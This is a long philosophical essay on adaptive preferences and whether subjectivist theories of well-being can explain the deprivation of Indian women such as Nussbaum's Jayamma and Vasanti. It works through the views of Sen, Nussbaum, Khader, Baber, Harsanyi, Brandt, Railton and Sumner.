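Sen compared whole states, which differ in many ways besides schooling. In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used data on individuals to test whether deprivation makes people less aware of illness. If it does, the least educated should report no more illness than the well educated. The data were nationally representative and came from India's family health survey of 1998–99 and its sample surveys of 1995–96 and 2004.

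They found the opposite. According to the summary by Srinivasan and colleagues, the odds of reporting an illness were 1.49 times as high for people with no formal education as for more educated people. The odds of reporting sickness in the last 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no education as for those with post-secondary education. For example, if 1 in 11 people with post-secondary education reported being sick (odds of 1 to 10), then 1 in 5 people with no education would have done so (odds of 2.5 to 10).

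Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the test with a national survey from the first half of 2014, using a broader measure of social and economic status, and again found that people of lower status reported worse health. So it isn't generally true that poor Indians think they are well.

The evidence is mixed, however. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites Indian surveys in which richer people report more illness than poorer people, though the poor die younger. Dilip found that within Kerala, the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending group. Wealth and education may affect reporting differently, since money buys doctor's visits and therefore diagnoses. Researchers can find that higher-status people report more illness or less, depending on the survey and the measure of status.

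The results of Subramanian and colleagues also leave room for a good deal of under-reporting. For example, if 40% of the uneducated and 10% of the educated were ill, but only half of the ill uneducated people said so, the survey would find illness in 20% of the uneducated and 10% of the educated. It would correctly show a higher rate of illness among the uneducated, but miss half of their cases.

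Researchers have to examine people to find out how much illness they fail to report. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares people's survey answers with their diagnostic test results. The answers substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease, two of the main causes of death in the country. This supports Sen's warning to health officials, but it is weak evidence of adaptation, because high blood pressure often has no symptoms and a person can't resign herself to a condition she has never noticed.

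### Why a widow might answer that she was well

Many surveys ask people to sort their health into a few categories, and two people in the same state may choose different ones. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* describes this with thresholds. Everyone has an underlying level of health, and their answer changes when that level crosses a threshold. Suppose a widow and a widower both have a health level of 40 out of 100. He calls himself ill below 50, while she has had aches for years and thinks of illness as being unable to get up, so her threshold is 20. He will say he is ill and she will say she isn't, even if they feel equally bad and want equally to feel better.

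Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about something observable. Srinivasan and colleagues note that India's national surveys of the 1950s counted people as ill if they had been confined to bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, whereas later surveys relied on whether people felt unwell. But a widow with children to feed may carry on while seriously ill, so the stricter question is also biased.

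She may also know that she is ill and prefer not to tell a stranger. The narrator of Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", which Nussbaum quotes, says that "women feel ashamed to be upset about the injustice they encounter". The same narrator also claims that neglect doesn't hurt people who think little of themselves, which is a different condition, because a woman who is ashamed of being upset does feel hurt.

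Widows can reveal much more when asked in a different way. In 2004, Mohindra and colleagues interviewed ten women in rural Kerala who had been widowed for a median of 15 years. Local women asked open questions in the widows' homes, out of the family's hearing where possible. One widow, Elsamma, said she had tried three times to drown herself when her children were small. Amina described nursing a bedridden husband for ten years on a labourer's wage of 20 rupees, and taking her children out of school after the fourth standard. Geeta's in-laws blamed her for her husband's drinking and his suicide. Ten women in Kerala sixty years later can't tell us what the widows near Calcutta felt. But these women plainly still minded hardship, and some had been through things a person might well keep from an official with a questionnaire.

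Some widows may not have answered at all. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in household surveys, the person who reports an illness need not be the one who has it. If the investigators of 1944 spoke mainly to heads of households, a widower would often have answered for himself, while a son or brother-in-law would have given his own opinion of a widow's health.

None of these explanations requires a widow to have lost any desire, and all of them support Sen's case against using such answers to measure welfare. An official planning clinics will send doctors to the wrong houses whether the widows have low standards, are ashamed to complain or have relatives who don't notice. But a subjectivist about well-being can accept that the answers are misleading and say that they mislead us about the widows' own attitudes, which on her view determine their well-being.

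Changed standards could be a more serious problem for subjectivists who think a person is well off if she judges her life to be going well. If a widow comes to judge her life by what widows can expect, and finds it satisfactory, her lower standard has changed the judgment that this theory relies on. But the investigators asked the widows about their health, and a woman can rate her health as good for a widow and still think her life is miserable.

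The survey would be a counterexample to desire theory only if the widows had stopped wanting to be well, or had never wanted it. It is hard to believe that they didn't want relief from pain and fever, though easier to believe that they didn't want medical treatment or a fair share of the food. To find out, an investigator would have had to ask a widow whether she would see a doctor if it cost her nothing and nobody thought worse of her for going.

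## Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nobody can now ask the widows of 1944 whether they wanted a doctor, but Nussbaum did talk to women in India about what they had put up with. She describes three cases that are easy to confuse.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, which a wife had to bear because she had left her own family and depended on her husband. She eventually left him and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

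Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that gave women the heavier jobs, paid them less than men and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She wasn't meek, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity. But she saw nothing wrong with the pay or the housework. She accepted them as the way things were and didn't waste energy longing for something else.

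The third case is a group of women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. According to Nussbaum, they weren't angry about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy, because they had never known anything else. After a government consciousness-raising programme, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept the flies off their food and washed more often. They answered "We are cleaner now", almost in chorus, when Nussbaum asked what had changed most.

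Nussbaum describes two stages in such a change. A woman first comes to see that her situation is bad, and then sees herself as a citizen with a right to a better one. Vasanti had always thought her situation bad, but she took years to conclude that her husband was violating her rights. Jayamma and the villagers had not reached the first stage, since they did not think that the pay or the water was bad.

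Only the first stage bears directly on well-being. Vasanti's bruises hurt just as much before she had the concept of a right. Acquiring the concept might even have made her unhappier for a while, because she would then have felt wronged as well as hurt. Nussbaum counts such a change as progress even if it hasn't yet led to better treatment, which makes sense if she is asking about justice.

### Between counting every preference and counting none

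She asks which basic principles of justice a constitution should contain, and she places her answer between two extremes.

Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal standing in politics and bases policy on some way of adding them up. It is a view about politics, so a subjectivist about well-being can reject it. Nussbaum sees the appeal of respecting what people choose, but subjective welfarism gives no grounds for criticising an unjust institution that people have got used to. It implies that Jayamma should get low pay if she accepts it, and that villagers who don't agitate for clean water don't need it.

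The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Nussbaum cites, adds that laws help to create preferences. Studies have found that people value an object more when they already own it than when they could buy it. The law's initial distribution of property therefore affects what people want, so a legislator who defends that distribution by pointing to those wants is arguing in a circle.

Platonism, at the other extreme, holds that people's actual wants do nothing to show that something is good. A platonist would bring the villagers clean water because it is good, and would give no weight to whether they were later glad of it. Nussbaum thinks this shows too little respect for what people learn from experience.

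Nussbaum's own view starts from a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, meaning the ability to form one's own idea of a good life; affiliation with other people; relations with animals and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. A capability has to be a real opportunity. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum gives the example of women who have a legal right to take part in politics but lack the capability because they face violence if they leave the house.

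Under Nussbaum's approach, citizens choosing basic principles give weight to a habitual preference for having something on her list, but not to an equally habitual preference for going without it. She therefore doesn't need to know how a preference arose. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages gets no weight, whether it came from working at the kiln, from her mother or from her own reflection.

Desire still has a secondary role in helping to show what belongs on Nussbaum's list. She used to say little about property rights, partly because American lawyers so often invoked them against redistribution. She gave property a prominent place after finding that women in India cared intensely about holding land in their own names. She is less sure about including relations with nature. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on it, while some participants from South Asia thought it a romantic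 flourish when people were suffering.

Nussbaum also gives desire a small role in justifying the list. Women who learn to read are glad of it and don't want to go back, which she takes as a sign that a constitution protecting such things would be stable. She also considers women who do return to an earlier way of life, such as Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who gave up the veil and later regretted it. Khala still believed in having the choice, and when a lobby asked her to help make the veil compulsory for all Pakistani women, she vehemently opposed it.

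Nussbaum considers the objection that any regime could justify itself by the desires it has produced. She answers that some desires, including those for food, health and security, are fairly permanent, and that culture can blunt them but not remove them. This seems right, but it makes the villagers a weaker example, because they presumably already wanted food and health before the programme arrived.

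### From a constitution to a life

Even if Nussbaum is right about constitutions, we can conclude that Jayamma is worse off without equal pay only if equal pay would make her own life better whether or not she wants it. The case for a constitutional guarantee doesn't show that it would. A state should guarantee freedom of worship even to a man who will never worship, because he might change his mind, his neighbours need that freedom, and no government should have the power to take it away. The guarantee may still do nothing for him. Equal pay at the kiln would likewise be fair even if it did Jayamma no good.

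Nussbaum finds it implausible that preferences could be a good measure of people's quality of life and a bad basis for political principles, because she thinks the same defects spoil both uses. But some defects are specific to politics. As Sunstein points out, a legislator who justifies a law by citing preferences that the law itself shaped is arguing in a circle, whether or not anyone is badly off under the law.

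Nussbaum comes closer to a claim about well-being when she argues that lacking a basic capability matters in itself, not only because the person minds. A subjectivist can still say that it matters only as an injustice. Nussbaum could reply that it is also bad for the woman herself, because the capabilities are good for every human being. That would be an objective theory of well-being, but she presents her list of capabilities as a political account that people with different ideas of the good life can share.

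People can also have an opportunity without benefiting from it. A villager who has a clean tap but keeps drinking from the pond has the capability to drink safe water, yet she still gets ill.

### Who is to say?

Feminists who criticise what other women want are often accused of paternalism, and of colonialism too when the critic is American and the women are Indian. Nussbaum's main answer is that governments should aim to give people capabilities and leave them free not to use them. Jayamma should be able to earn as much as a man, but nobody should make her take the better job. Nussbaum compares this to religious liberty, where a state can impose no religion and still require citizens to respect each other's freedom of conscience. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she says that aiming at capability only partly avoids the problem, because her list of capabilities assumes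 a more critical use of reason than many people practise.

On colonialism she quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote from a British prison that Indians had "developed the mentality of a good country-house servant". He thought the greatest triumph of British rule was making Indians accept their place in it as natural. So a leader of the independence movement found it useful to say that subject people adapt to their subjection, and he didn't mean it as an insult to Indian minds.

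The philosopher Serene Khader wants to criticise such preferences while treating the women as people who make reasonable decisions. Khader (2009) rejects the seemingly more respectful approach of criticising a preference only when the person didn't form it autonomously. She argues that this approach picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. She concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

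Khader's 2011 book defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and that the person might change if they examined it critically and came to live in better conditions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes this definition. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to form unconsciously or irrationally. She also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray the women as mere victims.

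Khader wrote this definition for people deciding when to intervene, and it may serve them well. It is less useful for arguing against subjectivists, who will deny that Jayamma's flourishing can conflict with preferences she is content with.

Khader lists three mistakes that outsiders make, and her list is useful whichever theory is right. The first is to treat a choice between bad options as a sign of what the woman wants. Onlookers seem prone to this mistake. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, finds that people often attribute adaptive attitudes to her. The second is to overlook an imposed trade-off. A woman may have unprotected sex with a husband who might have HIV because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a deprived one.

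Khader also rejects the idea, which she attributes to Sen and Nussbaum among others, that deprived women generally don't feel entitled to what is good for them. They accept some losses and resist others. Nussbaum's own account of Jayamma supports Khader, since Jayamma stood up for her body but not for her wages.

To avoid paternalism, Khader proposes that interveners start from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the women concerned. She thinks this also answers the charge of imperialism, because such a vague idea isn't specific to one culture. The method works well for finding out whether a village wants a well or a bus. But Khader admits that some people really don't prefer to flourish. Discussion won't solve the problem in those cases, and the interveners must either give way or act on a judgment that the woman rejects.

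In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) argues that Nussbaum's state would disrespect some citizens even if it didn't interfere with them. Perfectionism here means an objective theory of the human good. Terlazzo argues that a state owes its citizens two kinds of respect. It must let them live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum's state does by offering opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. But it must also recognise the value of preferences that conflict with Nussbaum's list. If a woman's religion teaches her to stay out of politics, Nussbaum's state will leave her alone but officially regard her preference as defective.

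Nussbaum might reply that only preferences formed under unjust deprivation are suspect, and all her examples are of that kind. On that view, the state would accept the woman's preference if she grew up rich and doubt it if she grew up poor, though she might hold it for the same reasons either way. This isn't obviously more respectful.

Terlazzo's objection has force against a government, which speaks for all its citizens, but it doesn't settle whether the woman's life is going well. People often think a friend is wrong about what is good for him without respecting him any less, and they are sometimes right. The reviewer of Khader's book makes a similar point about her rejection of autonomy. It may be wrong to urge people to abandon parts of their culture, but it doesn't follow that they formed their preferences autonomously.

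### Women who never preferred it

All of these writers assume that many deprived women want what deprivation has left them. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that this is mostly false, because the women made the best of bad options and would have chosen better ones if they could. So a theory that defines benefit by preferences already implies that better options would benefit them.

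Baber's argument depends on what a preference is. For her, to prefer clean water is to be disposed to choose it over dirty water, given the relevant information and time to think, whether or not one yearns for it. She uses her own dieting as an example. She has lost her craving for bread and cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but she still prefers to eat them, because she would do so again if they didn't make her gain weight. Losing the craving spares her frustration, but she would be better off still if she could eat the cheese without gaining weight.

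If this is right, a woman who has stopped longing for schooling would still be better off with it, provided she would choose it. On theories that count only what people actively want, she loses nothing by going without schooling once she is content without it.

The reply works best for Vasanti. On Baber's reconstruction, she most preferred a home without beatings, then a home with beatings, then homelessness, and she believed that only the last two were open to her. When she left, her family took her back, contrary to custom, so the option she ranked highest turned out to be available. Nussbaum more or less agrees, saying that Vasanti's adaptation was the shallowest of the three. Even without Baber's account of preference, the case is no evidence against subjectivism, because Vasanti wanted the violence to stop and it didn't, which made her badly off on any ordinary desire theory.

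The villagers are a harder case. Baber thinks they reasoned by induction that, since nothing had ever improved, there was no point in getting upset. She finds it absurd to suppose that before the programme they would have told a visitor that they enjoyed malnutrition and didn't care for clean water. They demanded change once they learned that it was possible.

That is convincing about hunger and sickness, which nearly everyone minds. But someone who doesn't prefer dirty water to clean water may be indifferent between them. The women reported with some pride that they were cleaner. They may always have wanted to be clean, or the programme may have taught them to care about it.

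Baber contrasts Nussbaum's women with the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, some of whom became attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber says the hostages' preferences had really changed, so they weren't eager to escape when they had the chance, whereas the women took better options as soon as they could. But people also eagerly accept things they have only just learned to want. A boy whose classmates have persuaded him that he needs a certain pair of trainers will eagerly accept them if his mother offers. To find out what the villagers preferred beforehand, someone would have had to offer them a clean tap before the programme began.

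Baber has little trouble explaining why Jayamma worked for less than the men. Jayamma was supporting children on her own, and it is hard to believe that she would have turned down equal pay. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma thought things couldn't change, which fits Baber's account at least as well as Nussbaum's. Baber also objects that Nussbaum is speculating when she says Jayamma lacked a concept of her own rights.

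Housework is different, because Jayamma might refuse her husband's help if she thinks it is a wife's job. Baber explains such cases too, by suggesting that people may not know that others live by different norms. She cites surveys in which many women, including 96% of those in Rwanda, said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. Some may only have been reporting the local rules. In Nigeria the share who said this fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and across several countries education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber suggests that women with more education and money know more about how other people live and so can tell what is customary from what is right.

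They may well know more, but schooling could also change what a woman values, and we can't tell from these figures which happened. Baber accepts that some women might prefer a code that subordinates them even if they knew all about the alternatives. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* describes women who still prefer subordination after receiving small loans that were supposed to empower them, and argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber can explain this satisfactorily. Baber could answer that a loan doesn't change what the neighbours will say, so the women's options may still be poor. That could be true in many cases, but if she gives this answer whenever a woman declines a better option, no behaviour could count against her theory.

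Showing that Jayamma could be better off also doesn't show that she is badly off. Baber says that her own ideal is limitless wealth and complete idleness, which she can't have either. Both women would prefer something to what they have, but a ranking of their preferences doesn't show how much they would prefer it. Baber acknowledges this, and presents her view as an account of when one situation is better for a person than another. That is enough to explain why the kiln should pay Jayamma more. But to explain why her life is going badly and a professor's isn't, a subjectivist would also have to measure how strong preferences are, and Baber distrusts such measurements.

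Baber also thinks that when someone really has acquired a taste for her circumstances, satisfying it usually benefits her, and that if she is still badly off, it is because she can't get something she would like even more. If Jayamma has come to want her kitchen to herself, a husband who insisted on cooking, on principle, would probably annoy her and do her no good. Nussbaum needn't object, since she wants Jayamma to have the choice, however she uses it.

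But this compares getting what Jayamma now wants with not getting it. Her present preference for an empty kitchen doesn't show whether her life would have been better if she had never acquired that preference. Ehnmark wanted to drive off with two armed men, and most people would say it was better for her that she didn't. A subjectivist can agree, because Ehnmark also wanted to stay alive and had presumably wanted that long before the robbery. Jayamma may never have had an earlier wish about the housework that conflicted with her present one.

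## What Jayamma would want with full information and free of pressure

Even if Jayamma never wanted help with the housework, she might have wanted it under better conditions. Perhaps she accepts her life only because she doesn't know certain facts or has never had the peace to think about it. If her well-being depends on what she would want without those obstacles, a subjectivist can agree that she is badly off and still hold that her own attitudes determine what benefits her.

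But the correction must not rest on a view about what is good for her. Someone who discounts Jayamma's acceptance because he thinks doing all the housework is bad for any woman has given up subjectivism.

Her wages are an easy test, because she almost certainly had a use for more money. The housework is a harder test if we add some details that Nussbaum doesn't report. Suppose Jayamma thinks cooking is a wife's work, takes pride in it, and would send her husband away from the stove if he offered to help. She also knows how many hours it takes and how tired it leaves her.

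### Taking away her mistakes

The mildest way to correct people's preferences is to remove only their ignorance. The economist Christopher Bliss, whom Nussbaum discusses, measures living standards by people's own preferences but lets an expert overrule people in a poor country who don't realise how unhealthy they are. Nussbaum likens this to giving someone glasses.

Harsanyi, the economist who proposed the principle of preference autonomy, thought it absurd that we should have as much duty to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. So he distinguished manifest preferences from true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones his behavior shows, and they may rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. His true preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state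 of mind best suited to rational choice.

Jayamma thought the pay at the kiln would never change. She may never have heard of the 1976 Indian law that required equal pay for men and women who did the same or similar work. If she learned about it and worked out what the extra money would buy for her children, she would presumably want the men's wage, without anyone having to tell her that equality is good.

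Full information and freedom from pressure would do much less to change Jayamma's views about housework. She could learn that husbands cook in other places and still think this has no bearing on where she lives. Her reasoning is also valid. She thinks wives should cook, and she is a wife, so she concludes that she should cook.

Nussbaum complains that Harsanyi doesn't describe the required state of mind further, and that several women in her examples seem to lack it. Vasanti was frightened of her husband, and Jayamma was used to thinking that unequal control of the household's money was women's lot. But if a woman has to be free of fear and traditional hierarchy, and sure of her own worth, before her preferences count as her true ones, Harsanyi's account is far from letting people's wants decide what benefits them.

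He does give a hint, which helps with Vasanti but not with Jayamma. His list of things that spoil manifest preferences includes strong emotions that hinder a person's choice at the moment. Terror is one of these, and we don't need a theory of the good life to discount a choice made in terror, just as we would discount one made in a rage. But Jayamma is calm. Her attitude is a habit, and habits aren't generally a defect in reasoning. She also habitually looks after her children, and nobody thinks she would have to lose that habit to choose rationally.

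When Harsanyi adds up social utility, he also excludes true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Nussbaum takes this as a sign that his theory rests on Kant's ideal of a community of equals who respect one another. She may be right about his politics, but the exclusion concerns what society owes people. Harsanyi could consistently say that hurting others benefits a sadist and that nobody has a duty to help him do it.

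### Brandt's therapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt replaced the vague state of mind with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person gathers the available facts that bear on one of her desires, then brings them to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect the desire. Nobody may sway her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificial moods such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it, and otherwise irrational. Brandt thought that desires come partly from conditioning, so a person might have to recall a fact many times before it weakened an old association.

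Brandt named four kinds of mistake that the therapy would correct, and we can check Jayamma's desires for each. The simplest is a desire that depends on a false belief. If she sends her husband away because she thinks men can't learn to cook, eating a few good meals cooked by men would correct her. But Brandt doesn't count values as facts, so the therapy can't correct her belief that cooking is a wife's duty.

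People also generalise from unusual examples. Perhaps the only man on Jayamma's street who cooked was a drunkard whose wife had left him, and she has thought of male cooks as pitiable ever since. Thinking about a wider range of men could change her view.

A more promising category is attitudes that people learn from their culture, by example and instruction, and would never have formed from experience of the thing itself. Brandt's examples were aversions to garbage collecting and to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality. Jayamma's attitude to men in kitchens looks similar, since a child who hadn't been taught to care who cooked would hardly mind. Nussbaum replies that such a child might also lack an aversion to cruelty, concern for the poor and a passion for justice. The therapy would remove these too if it removed everything a person could only have learned from her culture.

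Brandt knew that people have to deal with others' disapproval, but he thought intense concern about it rested on a false belief, that the attitudes of others are crucially important for an adult. Whether that belief is false depends on what the adult cares about, as Nussbaum says, and also on her situation. A professor can ignore his neighbours' disapproval, but Jayamma might need her neighbours to lend her rice or watch her children while she is at the kiln.

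Finally, early deprivation can make a desire too strong. Brandt's example, from a newspaper advice column, is a wealthy man who had grown up fatherless in the Depression and still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Rats that have gone hungry hoard food in a similar way. Deprivation seems to have left Jayamma wanting too little instead. Brandt's category doesn't cover that, and extending it would be awkward, because Nussbaum already asks how he can call the man's desire exaggerated without a theory of how much money it is reasonable to want. She notes that he elsewhere called suicide for love irrational because the person has a good chance of meeting someone they like at least as well, which isn't really a neutral statement of fact.

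Brandt doesn't need to know how much thrift is reasonable to say how much of the rich man's thrift is irrational. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". The excess is whatever part of the man's thrift would go away if he kept thinking about his bank balance.

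This test is purely causal, and it has a strange result for Jayamma. The more thoroughly her upbringing shaped her attitude, the less the facts will change it, and the more rational it will count as. A girl whose mother taught her half-heartedly could come out of the therapy wanting help, while a girl whose mother was relentless would not.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, gives two readings of the therapy. On what it calls the democratic interpretation, any desire that survives the therapy counts as rational, even if it survives through sheer stubbornness. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives because the person, knowing the facts, recognises that it is rational. We could then discount an attitude of Jayamma's that was merely stubborn, but something other than the therapy would be making desires rational, which Brandt was trying to avoid.

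### Jayamma and her better-informed self

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an ordinary person, A, and an adviser, A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to find himself in A's position. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. A may badly need more information, for instance, while A+ has no use for it.

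Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how soon they would help, and he would want Lonnie to want them instead of milk.

Jayamma-Plus would be a better judge than a Jayamma who knew only a few more facts. Jayamma-Plus knows how the first month of shared cooking would go, whether Jayamma could get used to it, and how Jayamma would feel about it after a year.

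Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jayamma would welcome the extra rest with strength 5, but expects mockery from the neighbours, which she minds with strength 4, and spoiled food, which she minds with strength 2. The total is 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so she prefers to cook. Jayamma-Plus knows that the neighbours will lose interest and the husband will learn, so the mockery and the spoiled food each count for only 1. The total becomes 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and she would want Jayamma to want the help. But if Jayamma also minds, with strength 6, that a man is doing a wife's work, the total only rises from −7 to −3, and she would still rather refuse the help even though all the new facts favour accepting it.

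Lonnie wants to feel better, and his craving defeats that purpose. To show that Jayamma makes a similar mistake, the adviser has to find a purpose of hers that her attitude defeats, and there may well be one. Nussbaum, discussing the economist Gary Becker, distinguishes general preferences from particular ones. Becker argued that women and minorities often get too little training because they have grown up believing that they can't do certain things. A woman's general preference for a flourishing life may be sound, while false beliefs distort her particular preference for little schooling. Likewise, if Jayamma most wants an easier life for her daughter, but her example is teaching the daughter to serve, then her general wish counts against her particular one.

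A subjectivist can often rely on facts and logic in this way, because most people have general wishes that their circumstances frustrate. But if Jayamma's most general wish is to be a good wife as her mother understood it, the adviser has no broader wish to appeal to.

Railton expects that A+ will usually recommend what goes with physical and psychological well-being, so Jayamma-Plus would probably be against Jayamma carrying heavier loads than the men. But he allows that some people may by nature need unappetising things to flourish, and he thinks it would be wishful thinking to rule this out.

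A subjectivist can use Railton's account, though it isn't obvious that the account is still subjectivist. Railton says that something is good for Lonnie because of the facts about Lonnie and his circumstances that would lead the adviser to want it, not because the adviser wants it. Similarly, uranium has a certain chance of decaying because of facts about uranium, not because of a physicist's estimate. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reads Railton as holding that such values consist of natural facts independent of subjective opinions. But these facts include Lonnie's tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and facts about what a person is disposed to want are still facts about his attitudes.

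### What the films teach

Nussbaum's main objection is that these filters seem to work only because their inventors have built their own values into them. Her best example is a set of videos that the Self-Employed Women's Association, a trade union of poor women based in Ahmedabad, made about women like its members. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who worked on the videos, said in 1992 that women who saw other poor women working as health workers in them gained the confidence to learn such work too.

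Suppose Jayamma watches one of the union's films and comes home wanting a better job. Most people would say the film had helped her see her situation clearly. But videos can also teach a woman to hide in the house all day or, as violent pornography may do, to believe that she was made for physical abuse. Both kinds of film change what she wants by showing her things. Nussbaum thinks we approve of the union's films and not the others because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good. She doubts that there is a purely formal way to tell the two kinds apart.

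A subjectivist's obvious answer is that the union's film is true. Poor women can become health workers, whereas women don't thrive on abuse, even if a film suggests they do. Confidence can also be accurate or inaccurate. If seven in ten women like Jayamma would pass the training, and she puts her chances at one in ten, a film that raises her confidence corrects a mistake about probability. This answer works even when a prejudice fulfils itself, as Becker thought it could. If employers believe that women are less productive, women may train less and so become less productive. Even if no woman at the kiln can then do the skilled job, it is still false that none could learn it.

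Films can mislead without showing anything false, though. One director could film only contented wives at their stoves, and another only wives who left and prospered. A subjectivist will say that Jayamma should see both films, and all the others, because full information includes them all.

But it is doubtful that this gives a definite result. Railton suggests that we could work out what A+ would want by adding A's new beliefs a few at a time, if the order makes no difference in the end, which he admits is a big "if". If what Jayamma ended up wanting depended on which film she saw first, then whoever arranged the showing, whether a union, a husband or an AI system, would partly determine what is good for her.

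The films give her more than information. For example, she may come to feel that her tiredness matters as much as her husband's. She hadn't misjudged any probability before, and it isn't clear which fact she has learned.

Nussbaum makes a similar complaint about the rule that nobody may put pressure on Brandt's patient. She approves of the rule, because women under oppression often say something different to people they trust, but she thinks it reflects Brandt's own love of independence. A subjectivist can answer that the rule is just good interviewing. Mohindra's team talked to the Kerala widows out of their families' hearing to learn what the widows thought, and needed no view about what widows ought to want. This answer works if Jayamma has an opinion that she keeps to herself, but if pressure in childhood formed the only opinion she has, interviewing her alone won't uncover another.

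In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why a subjectivist should care about better-informed preferences. A subjectivist can't say they are more accurate, because she thinks there is no independent fact about Jayamma's good for them to match.

The subjectivist's best reply is that the facts matter because the person herself cares about them. Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will settle his stomach, so he already cares whether it will. And as Railton points out, someone who became convinced that she wouldn't want a thing on full reflection would presumably count this against pursuing it. But on this reply, the facts can correct a person's wants only where they bear on something she cares about, and a Jayamma who wants above all to be a wife like her mother will still send her husband away from the stove.

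### An adviser who may be a stranger

Even if full information would change Jayamma's mind about the kitchen, Jayamma-Plus may be too different from Jayamma to speak for her. Jayamma-Plus knows the wages at every kiln in India, the history of marriage, and what it would be like to be a surgeon, so she might find Jayamma's concerns dull.

Railton's rule deals with part of this. An adult who finds picture books boring can still want a small child to enjoy them, and Jayamma-Plus can recommend things that she would no longer enjoy herself. But Railton admits that it may be psychologically impossible for A+ to set aside his present desires entirely when he imagines himself in A's place. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, like an instrument that disturbs what it measures. Asking people about their ordinary preferences can disturb those preferences too, so he thinks the problem calls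 for caution and a theory of the disturbance, but doesn't justify scepticism.

The problem is worse if the information itself causes the disturbance. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person can't know some lives from the inside while also knowing the others. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options exist. Jayamma's contentment may be like that. Someone who vividly knows what it is like to share a household as an equal can't also know at first hand what it is like to cook supper every night without ever thinking of the alternative. She could forget each life before she tried the next, but then she would have trouble comparing them.

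If we idealise Jayamma more modestly, by giving her only five new facts, she is plainly still Jayamma, but five facts are less likely to change an attitude she has had since childhood. Suppose a much better-informed adviser did recommend an equal household, and Jayamma listened to all the adviser's reasons and still felt only distaste. It would then be hard to see how the supposed good of an equal household mattered to her, and the best reason for being a subjectivist was the thought that a person's good has to matter to her.

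### Whether the standard is her own

An autonomy condition requires Jayamma's preferences to be really her own, but does not change them. Elster's contrast between adaptive and autonomous wants was an early version, though he applied it to social choice.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner applies the idea to well-being in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that a person is well off to the extent that she is satisfied with her life, provided that her assessment of it is informed and autonomous. He requires less information than Railton does, because he thinks facts matter only if they would change her assessment. If a wife learns that her husband deceived her for years, Sumner leaves it to her to decide whether her happiness was a sham or she was happy all the same.

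Sumner requires autonomy because of people like those Sen describes, who may be satisfied because others have trained them to expect little. But he can't treat every upbringing as suspect, because everyone gets her standards from somewhere. It seems natural to object only to an upbringing that leaves a person unable to criticise what it taught her.

Now suppose that Jayamma learned how to judge such matters from the same people who taught her to keep the kitchen. Her ability to reflect and criticise is intact. But when she asks whether she is living as she should, she judges by the standard she was taught, that of a good wife. She finds that she meets it, so she sees no reason to object to the housework.

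Even if Jayamma's satisfaction failed Sumner's condition, it wouldn't follow that she is badly off. We would only have lost a reason to think she is doing well. To show that she is badly off, Sumner would have to say how she would assess her life if she were autonomous, and he would then need an imaginary Jayamma, as Railton does.

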